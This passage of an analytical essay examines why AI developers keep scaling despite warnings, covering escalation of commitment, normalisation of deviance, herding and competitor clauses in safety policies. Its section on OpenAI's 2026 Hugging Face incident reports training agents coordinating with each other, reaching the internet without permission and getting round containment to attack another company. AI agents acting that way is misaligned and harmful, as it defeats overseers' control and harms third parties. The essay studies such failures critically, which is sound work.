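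*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) tested people with a choice that had a clear right answer. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for one that was better in every respect. Although 23% mistakenly kept the first ticket, most swapped. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own, so the work they had put in explains at most the rest.

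The broadest evidence comes from *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis that combines the results of more than 160 earlier studies. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time. However, a project that has consumed more money is usually closer to completion, and it often makes sense to finish something that is nearly done. On balance, past spending does seem to influence some decisions, but Staw's result, that responsibility for a failure makes people invest more in it, is too unreliable to assume it holds in any given boardroom.

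In four experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people responsible for a failing investment looked for unwelcome information as readily as everyone else. But they judged information that favoured reinvesting more generously, which partly explained why they reinvested more. A developer could therefore commission thorough safety tests, publish the results and still give the worst of them too little weight. At OpenAI, the leaders who have backed a model also decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, so this bias could affect their decisions, though that doesn't mean they misjudged GPT-6 Astra.

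Other people can also reward escalation. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that after an earlier investment in a project, observers rated decision-makers who put more into it as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. Without an earlier investment, the ratings were reversed. A chief executive who understands this may continue with a doubtful plan for the sake of his reputation, even if he feels no attachment to the money already spent.

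One proposed remedy is to have someone who did not make the first decision make the later one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support.

### How a rival makes it harder to quit

In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which competition almost by itself leads players to keep raising their bids. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, with bids rising in steps of five cents. The second-highest bidder must also pay their bid but gets nothing.

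Suppose Ann has bid $1.00 and Ben $0.95. If Ben quits, he loses $0.95. If he bids $1.05 and Ann quits, he pays $1.05 for a dollar and loses only $0.05. Ann then has the same problem, since she loses $1.00 by quitting and $0.10 by winning at $1.10. By this point the auctioneer collects more than $2.00 in total for a $1.00 prize.

Ben does not have to be certain that Ann will quit. Let p be the probability that she does, and suppose that he will give up if she bids again. Bidding $1.05 then gives him an expected payoff of

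p × (−0.05) + (1 − p) × (−1.05) = p − 1.05.

Quitting loses Ben $0.95, so bidding is better whenever p, the chance that his next bid wins, is above 10%. The threshold is the same when the bids have reached $5.00 and $4.95, because he would again be adding ten cents for a chance to win a dollar. So Ben can ignore everything he has already bid, as economists recommend, and still end up paying several dollars to win one dollar.

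The dollar auction differs from Staw's experiment, where the students had no competitor. In the auction, a bidder who stops gets nothing for their earlier bids, and each keeps bidding in the hope that the other will stop first. Both would have done better by not entering. Barry O'Neill, a political scientist, later showed that bidders can avoid this if they have the same budget and know it, because the first can open with a bid that leaves the second no reason to join.

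AI developers resemble the two bidders in that each pays for its chips and training runs whether or not its model is the best. But a developer in second place still has customers and can use its chips for something else. The pressure to keep spending is much weaker when the runner-up keeps most of what it paid for. It is stronger if a developer expects the leader to gain a permanent advantage, in which case the reasoning is close to that of the race models.

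Rivalry may also impair judgement. In a 2005 study of live and internet auctions, Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and J. Keith Murnighan proposed that rivalry, time pressure and an audience put bidders in a state of competitive arousal, in which beating the other person starts to matter more than the value of the object. This can make people exceed limits they had set for themselves. The effect should be strongest late in an auction, when only one or two rivals remain.

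A launch planned around a competitor's announcement resembles a live auction in some ways. But a bidder has seconds to respond, whereas a developer has weeks of tests and meetings before it releases a model, so any excitement has time to fade. Competitive arousal explains a hurried launch date better than it explains ten-year spending plans.

### Why people with doubts go along

Some people at a company may have doubts long before its leaders do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has given an account of why such people feel bound to continue. Her best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one turns for home without a word, the other can fairly object, even though neither made a promise.

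Gilbert's explanation is that two people walking together have each openly shown a willingness to do so, and both know it. This gives them what she calls a joint commitment to do something as a single body. Neither can cancel it alone, because they hold it together. Each owes it to the other to play a part, and if one drops out without the other's agreement, the other has standing to complain.

Gilbert applies the same idea to beliefs. Team members can be jointly committed to the view that a plan is sound, even if several of them privately doubt it. Someone who flatly contradicts that view in a meeting invites a rebuke, which is why people often begin such remarks with "speaking personally".

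A safety researcher might join an AI company on the shared understanding that it will build the most capable models and make them safe. If she later comes to think that a release is too dangerous, refusing to work on it means letting down colleagues who are still doing their part, and they may tell her so. This pressure does not depend on her salary or shares. It can also keep a team working on a plan that most members no longer believe in, because each doubter waits for someone else to speak. The team's leaders could reduce this pressure by agreeing at the start that anyone may call for a halt.

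Michael Bratman, another philosopher of shared action, disagrees that acting together creates such obligations by itself. On his account, two people can act together if each intends that they do so and fits her plans to the other's. Any obligation between them comes from something further, such as a promise or one person's reliance on the other. The researcher might then meet her obligations by giving notice and handing over her work properly.

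Gilbert's account also implies that gang members owe each other help in a robbery. She accepts this but holds that the obligation is not a moral one and that moral reasons can outweigh it. So even if Gilbert is right and Bratman is wrong, the researcher can be right to withdraw while her colleagues are entitled to complain. Gilbert's theory offers an explanation for the reluctance to withdraw, but it is a philosophical analysis and does not measure how often that reluctance keeps people at AI companies quiet.

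### What AI developers have committed themselves to

Anthropic's share prospectus records in unusual detail what a frontier developer has promised others. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the American securities regulator. It filed a public version on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

The largest commitments are contracts for computing power. Published totals differ because they cover different dates and count different things. Reuters, working from the earlier draft, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). In an amended filing, Anthropic put its committed spending at $895.4 billion as of 30 September, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure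 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion under contracts that apply "regardless of actual usage", according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is nearly twice the $131.7 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, estimated that the five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered the capacity. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026 and $68 billion in the third.

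Contracts like these can change a firm's best decision even if its leaders ignore sunk costs. Suppose a firm could earn 10 by releasing a risky model, but would pay 8 for computing power and expects to lose 4 through accidents and lawsuits. If it can cancel the computing contract, it stops, because it would lose 2 by releasing the model and nothing by stopping. If it has to pay the 8 either way, it releases the model, because it would lose 8 by stopping and still only 2 by releasing.

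The result changes again if the firm has another use for the chips. If it could earn 7 by running its older models on them, stopping would leave it only 1 worse off, and it would stop. Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it can supply, so it could probably use chips freed by a pause profitably, at least for a while. But according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, it also told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Older models would presumably earn less as rivals improved. The contracts therefore discourage Anthropic from pausing for a few weeks much less than from pausing for a year or more.

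Anthropic kept adding to its commitments in 2026, signing or amending several agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The timing is consistent with the view that past commitments make it hard to stop, but equally consistent with Anthropic expecting demand to grow even if everyone develops new models more slowly.

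Forecasts add to the pressure from contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, about four times its annualized revenue in mid-2026, and sought a valuation above $2 trillion partly on that basis. The company reached that valuation on its first day of trading but was later worth about $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reported. A developer that has sold shares on a forecast has to explain any delay that puts the forecast at risk. Promises to customers can also bind a company, as they did Boeing after it assured airlines that their pilots would not need simulator training for the 737 MAX.

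A single special share gives Anthropic's founders, voting as a group, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so a stock-market listing does not give outside shareholders control. The founders can therefore resist investors who want faster releases, but they also chose Anthropic's strategy and will decide whether to continue with it. The remedy that Dunegan and colleagues tested would give that decision to other people. A trust with no financial stake in the company is due to elect most of the board, which might help, although Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for good governance and doubts that it is one for AI safety.

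A company can find it harder to set aside its founding purpose than a contract. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated that to address AGI's effects on society it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. If a company with such a purpose falls behind for the sake of safety, it will seem to be giving up that purpose, and people who joined because of it may see a halt as a betrayal. A mission can also include a reason to stop. In the same charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before it did.

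### Escalation or a sound investment

One objection to this view is that AI developers may be continuing because they expect to make money. Staw's students put money into a division that had lost money for years. But Anthropic's revenue for each dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company made an operating profit that quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the next. A board that knew nothing of the company's past could decide from those figures to buy more chips.

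Future returns can also explain why a developer releases a model after worrying tests. By the time it tests the finished model, it has paid for most of the training, but nearly all the revenue is still to come. Even a firm that ignores the money it has already spent will therefore find release more attractive than it would have found the whole project at the start.

Financially, then, the leading developers do not look much like the failing projects in this research. Their warning signs concern safety, and much of the harm would fall on other people. A developer can do very well commercially while its safety record gets worse. The experiments on escalation mostly concern lost money, so they give little idea of how people respond in that situation. People might respond more strongly, since it is painful to accept that one's work is dangerous, or hardly at all, if the danger seems remote. Also,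 not every disregarded warning is a case of escalation. With normalisation of deviance, people come to see a departure from safety standards as acceptable, whether or not they have anything invested in it.

To separate escalation from sound investment, one would have to compare decisions with the same prospects but different past commitments. Suppose a developer has two models with the same test results, expected revenue and competitors, but one cost ten times as much to train. If the developer accepts weaker safeguards for the expensive one, past spending is affecting the decision. The developer could also give the evidence on a single model to the executives who started the project and to a panel that had no part in it. If the executives consistently judged the same safeguards more leniently, that would suggest escalation, provided the two groups had held similar views about AI beforehand.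 Otherwise, the difference might only reflect the sort of people who start AI companies.

A more practical test uses a stopping rule. Before spending the money, a developer could write down which results would make it halt. If it then got those results and relaxed the rule, even though the expected benefits and its rivals' positions had not changed, escalation of commitment would be a likely explanation. If a rival had just released a similar model, competition would explain the change just as well.

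No study yet seems to show escalation of commitment in an AI developer. The contracts, forecasts and missions are real, but their effect on any particular decision is inferred, and some of that effect would be the same for a firm with no bias about its past. Anthropic also delayed a training run and held back new models after its listing, with all of these commitments in place, which is some evidence against a strong version of the view.

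## The view that precedent and industry practice define acceptable risk

People at an AI developer can also see a warning, discuss it properly and honestly conclude that the risk is acceptable. They need a standard to judge by, but there is no settled standard for frontier models. The nearest substitutes are what the company accepted last time and what its rivals accept now. Either can shift a little with every release, so a company that relies on them may come to take risks it would once have refused, without anyone deciding to be less careful.

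### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known study of this kind of drift is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. The joint also had the second ring as a backup. NASA and Thiokol judged the risk acceptable and kept flying.

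Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly discovered damage, formally recognised a danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. Each acceptance changed the standard for the next, because engineers compared new damage with damage the shuttle had already survived rather than with the original expectation of no damage. In 1985, after gas had burned through one ring and damaged the second, NASA's booster manager barred further launches, then waived the bar for every flight that followed.

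On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal. But their data were weak, since gas had leaked past the rings on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one. After NASA's managers objected, Thiokol's managers conferred on their own and withdrew the recommendation to wait. The engineers had been asked to show that the shuttle was unsafe to fly, although a contractor normally had to show that it was safe.

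In Vaughan's account, the managers followed NASA's rules, held the required reviews and discounted the engineers' worry because it lacked the kind of measurements those rules demanded. She rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Schedule pressure mattered, she argued, mostly because it shaped what people had come to regard as normal. If she is right, a company cannot prevent such a decision just by adding more reviews of the same kind.

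The engineers reasonably learned from earlier flights, but a run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there was about a 38% chance that the first 24 would all be safe. AI developers can learn still less from past releases, because each new model differs from the last and is usually more capable.

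### The analogy with AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms behind Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX crashes, and look for each at frontier developers.

Production pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and between the United States and China. It makes safety work look like an obstacle, and anyone who wants to wait has to prove the danger. People get false assurance from prior success when a model passes its tests and does no visible harm after release, because they then trust both the model and the tests more.

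Structural secrecy occurs when the way an organisation divides its work keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, even though nobody hides them. At Three Mile Island, operators had dealt with small faults informally for years, without reporting them systematically. Finally, independent oversight erodes when overseers come to rely on the people they oversee. Barkett and colleagues think this erosion may be the most advanced of the four in AI, since developers define, run and enforce the evaluations that should restrain them.

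The paper's evidence is stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others. Developers clearly do judge their own models. For structural secrecy, however, the paper relies on safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. Those resignations show disagreement about priorities, but leaders may have heard the warnings and rejected them.

The paper acknowledges limits to the comparison with NASA. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. AI developers are also much more aware of such risks than NASA was, and they employ large safety teams. A drift towards disaster can be fully documented only after the disaster, so the evidence available now is equally consistent with companies that are drifting and companies that are learning as they go.

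Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. These cases can show how drift leads to an accident but not how often it does, because the sample leaves out organisations that accepted anomalies and never had an accident.

### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face allows a partial test of this view because the company later published a timeline. Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face tuvo una fase* (2026) reports that an agent in training left a message asking other agents for help on 12 May, and that one reached the open internet without permission on 26 May. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an internal team noticed the access at the time. OpenAI let the evaluation run, according to Constantin's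 *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage on one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company closed one route, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the system and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to communicate, and within days they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the agents' activity to the break-in.

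Some OpenAI staff had known for about six weeks that agents could get past the limits set for them, though the company may not have foreseen an attack on another company. OpenAI's report admitted that, with hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later said he had found signs of action against Hugging Face accounts from 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed that activity, but that does not establish when its staff first learned of it.

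This looks like normalisation in some respects. People saw a departure from the rules, no outsider appeared to be harmed, and the work continued. After the July outage, OpenAI repaired the fault it had found and resumed testing without first requiring evidence that the agents had no other way round the controls. The burden of proof seems to have been on anyone who wanted to stop.

Other explanations also fit. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Staff cannot have learned to accept signs they missed. The team that noticed the internet access may not have told anyone with the power to stop the tests, or the engineers may have overestimated their repair. The episode also lasted only about two months, whereas the shuttle engineers accepted O-ring damage for more than four years.

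Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the staff thought at the time. Vaughan could reconstruct that for Challenger from the documents and testimony that official investigators had collected. OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) are similarly cautious in *Deviant Machines*. They compared 18 incidents involving AI agents, including this one, with theories of deviance from criminology and safety research, among them Vaughan's. They separate three claims: that events fit the pattern a theory describes, that the theory explains them at least as well as its rivals do, and that evidence shows the process it describes caused them. They call their comparisons "plausibility probes" rather than a causal test, so normalisation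 remains a hypothesis in their analysis. Their sample includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed.

OpenAI stopped treating the behaviour as normal once it had caused visible harm. By November, it held that frontier training should have no live internet access and was using its strongest models to attack its own containment. It also required safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These put the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. The reforms are compatible with an earlier drift, since NASA also redesigned the booster joints after Challenger.

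### Copying other companies

A company with no useful precedent of its own can look at what others do. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that uncertainty is one reason organisations in the same field become so alike. When people understand a technology poorly or cannot tell what success would look like, they copy organisations that seem legitimate or successful. Professionals who share a training also carry the same habits from one employer to another. Frontier AI has both the uncertainty and the mobile workforce.

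Copying a rival's decision to release a system can be sensible, because the rival may have evidence that the copier lacks. But if each developer copied the one before it, ten releases provide little more evidence of safety than the first.

The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that concern for reputation can make people copy others even when they have good information of their own. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private signal about whether the investment will pay off. Able managers get informative signals that tend to be the same, while poor managers get only noise, and nobody knows which managers are able.

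If the second manager makes a different choice from the first, observers suspect that at least one of them is a poor manager. She may therefore copy him even when her own information favors a different choice. If the investment fails, she shares the blame, because bad luck could have misled two able managers in the same way. The argument depends on able managers tending to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, disagreeing would not hurt either manager's reputation.

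Suppose an executive has worrying test results for a model much like one a rival has just released. If she approves it and both models cause harm, she has made the same mistake as her rival, but if she holds it back and the rival's model does no harm, she alone looks timid. She would feel this pressure even if her company had no customers to lose, which distinguishes herding from the competition in race models. The theory also implies that a cautious first mover can make it safer for others to be cautious. Neither paper studied AI developers, however, and it is hard to tell herding from rivalry in this business because both would lead firms to release similar products at similar times.

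Common practice is not a complete defence in court. In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings, and most owners did not supply their tugs with one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court in New York nevertheless held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

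By that reasoning, an AI developer could not escape liability just by showing that its rivals took the same risk. But a radio was cheap and reliable, and its benefit to a tug was obvious. A court would have more difficulty with a safeguard that used a fifth of a company's computing power and might not work.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out a further legal danger in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. If a company adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because a rival has none, it can hardly claim it did not foresee the resulting harm.

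### Competitor clauses

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to other developers' models.

| Developer | Provision as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
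| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to existing tools, including models with published weights |
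| Amazon | Considered what a model added to publicly available research and tools |

The clauses differ considerably in strength. Microsoft and Amazon described how they would measure danger but did not say that they would weaken anything in response to a rival. OpenAI said it would, but set conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that the rival's model was dangerous and poorly protected, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they were.

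Anthropic's clause grew broader over time. In 2023, the company wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and creating a serious risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

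In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards whatever its rivals did. The version effective from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix describes three situations in which its duties depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
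- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The old clause required Anthropic to maintain its safeguards, though a careless rival could give it a reason to relax them. Under the appendix, the strictest duties arise only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or when all its close competitors are careful. If four companies are level and one is careless, neither commitment to delay applies. Polborn's model of competing firms likewise made the laxest system decisive. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

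These duties may soon have practical consequences. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research. In November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold for accelerated research, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

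Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic would also need the evidence about competitors, and it acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack enough information. OpenAI has the same difficulty. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It would then struggle to meet its own clause's requirement to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards were weaker.

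OpenAI may change or drop its clause. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI still used the existing version to classify GPT-6 Astra on 1 September. The safety cases it has introduced since then require more evidence about its own models, but they do not establish whether OpenAI could still relax its requirements because a rival was careless.

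### Drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues suggest using public documents to test for drift. They would expect revisions to a company's safety framework to follow new safety findings if the company is learning, but to follow competitive events and make the framework more permissive if it is normalising risk.

Anthropic's revisions are mixed. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval produced rushed work. The same revision added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying that level to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the main danger was users getting around the safeguards, not employees stealing the model. That is a safety reason,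 but the timing was also convenient for the company because the change made the security level easier to meet.

Some later changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it added a requirement to disclose when it had removed material from the public versions. But it also stopped guaranteeing all staff with ordinary clearance access to the complete reports, and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 employees, which could make structural secrecy worse.

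The February 2026 rewrite fits drift best. Anthropic justified it by saying that harm could result if one careful developer paused while others continued, but conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". It was therefore responding to competition it expected rather than to a particular event. An Anthropic insider argued in the forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise its commitments if others did not make similar ones. If so, the change was smaller than it looked to people who had thought the earlier policy was binding.

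The research threshold is evidence on the other side. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and July 2026, both times choosing the reading that was harder to meet. A company determined to avoid the threshold would have had little trouble staying below it. Zinner reported that Anthropic nevertheless announced in November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold.

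### The marginal-risk defence

Companies defend competitor clauses by appealing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the models already available. If a rival offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, people who want to do harm can use that one. Stronger safeguards on other models then add expense and delay while protecting hardly anyone. Anthropic argued in its earlier policy that its contribution to the danger would be "small" in such a case, and OpenAI argued that the rival's release would limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

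The argument that safeguards against misuse achieve little once a less protected model is available is strongest when that model's weights are public, since anyone can copy it and nobody can withdraw it. The argument also depends on attackers knowing about the less protected model, being able to switch to it easily and gaining nothing from using two models together. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a well-known model and its safeguards stop them all. If a rival then releases an unprotected model and 700 of them switch, the safeguards still stop the other 300. Removing the safeguards would be harmless only if all 1,000 had switched.

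The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault puts more users in danger. Likewise, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model with the same, independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models could make each other more dangerous.

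A company would need good information about its rival to use the defence properly, but developers often have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and a company under pressure has an incentive to overrate its own precautions and underrate theirs.

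Even accurate comparisons can lead to a dangerous result if each one starts from the last. Suppose every release may add 5% to the accepted risk. After 20 releases, the accepted risk has reached

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times its starting level. If that level was a 1% chance of disaster, it is now about 2.65%, yet nobody ever approved an increase of more than 0.13 percentage points. Had the companies measured every release against the original level, the twentieth could have exceeded it by no more than 5%. NASA's engineers made a similar change of baseline when they began comparing O-ring damage with the damage on earlier flights.

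Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one company's defection makes several others lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer offers some defence against both. Two companies that keep such a promise cannot take turns undercutting each other's safeguards, but both can keep lowering their own as a careless third company does, provided they stay slightly more protective than it.

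The choice of comparison makes a large difference. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but one of their principles requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. A developer that compared itself with its most careful rival would be under pressure to improve, but competitor clauses mostly use the least careful rival as the benchmark.

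### When practice raises standards

Developers have already copied some precautions from one another. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and twelve other organisations had published their own by October 2025. The frameworks vary in strength, and some contain the clauses described above, but developers are now expected to have one or explain why they don't.

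In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic encourages other companies to adopt responsible practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He says other companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures.

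In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that applicants who want to seem a good fit may name a practice that did not really influence them, which could mislead rivals about what matters to recruits. He also considers Anthropic's own standards inadequate and thinks its example encourages others to race towards more powerful systems as well as to copy its precautions.

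Outside review may be another practice that spreads. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive unpublished data. METR was free to disagree publicly, and it did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published this, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It had already told investors that it might do so imminently, so the review may not have caused the announcement. Still, this is more independent scrutiny than one would expect if oversight were simply eroding.

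Companies have less reason to copy precautions that slow them down. Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard applies only when the cost is comparable, and it does not require Anthropic to delay a release in the meantime. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI hopes that other developers will adopt Anthropic's risk reports and published safety goals, but worries that they will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

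## The view that continuing to deploy is the responsible choice

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it argued that a careful company can make the world less safe by stopping. If so, a developer could take a known risk seriously and still conclude that it ought to deploy. Developers and their supporters also argue that they learn things from gradual release that they cannot learn from testing, that customers and courts reward safe products, and that delay leads to avoidable deaths and helps rival states. These arguments are largely independent, so someone can reject one and accept the others.

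### If the careful developers stop

Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that more careful companies could then no longer study safety or work for the public's benefit. The argument has three premises:

- Rivals will carry on if a careful company stops.
- The company really is safer than the rivals that would take its place.
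- Its presence at the frontier does more good than its own models and its part in the race do harm.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defends the premise about rivals in *responsible scaling policy v3*, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expects that Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company that is winning has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down. Some economists partly disagree with him about rivals. In Gan's race model, the other firms slow down a little when one does, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect the same response to a convincing commitment.

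Other critics doubt that the careful company is much safer. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the policy's rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic can answer that the argument only requires it to be safer than the company that would replace it, which may be true even if its own safeguards are inadequate.

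The evidence on whether Anthropic's presence does good is mixed, even by the company's own account. Its influence on what other developers publish is clearer than its influence on how fast they move. In its February announcement, Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that such policies had helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Its own rules had also led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act once a model crossed a danger threshold, and mostly they did not. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high.

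A careful company might reduce the risk from its rivals and still do more harm by staying than by leaving. Suppose rivals would create a 20% chance of disaster if the company left, and its research and example would cut that to 16% if it stayed. Its own models would add an independent 3% chance. The total would then be 1 − (0.84 × 0.97), or about 18.5%, so staying would lower the overall risk. But if competition from the company also made its rivals hurry, raising their part of the risk back to 18%, the total would be about 20.5%, and the company would do less harm by leaving.

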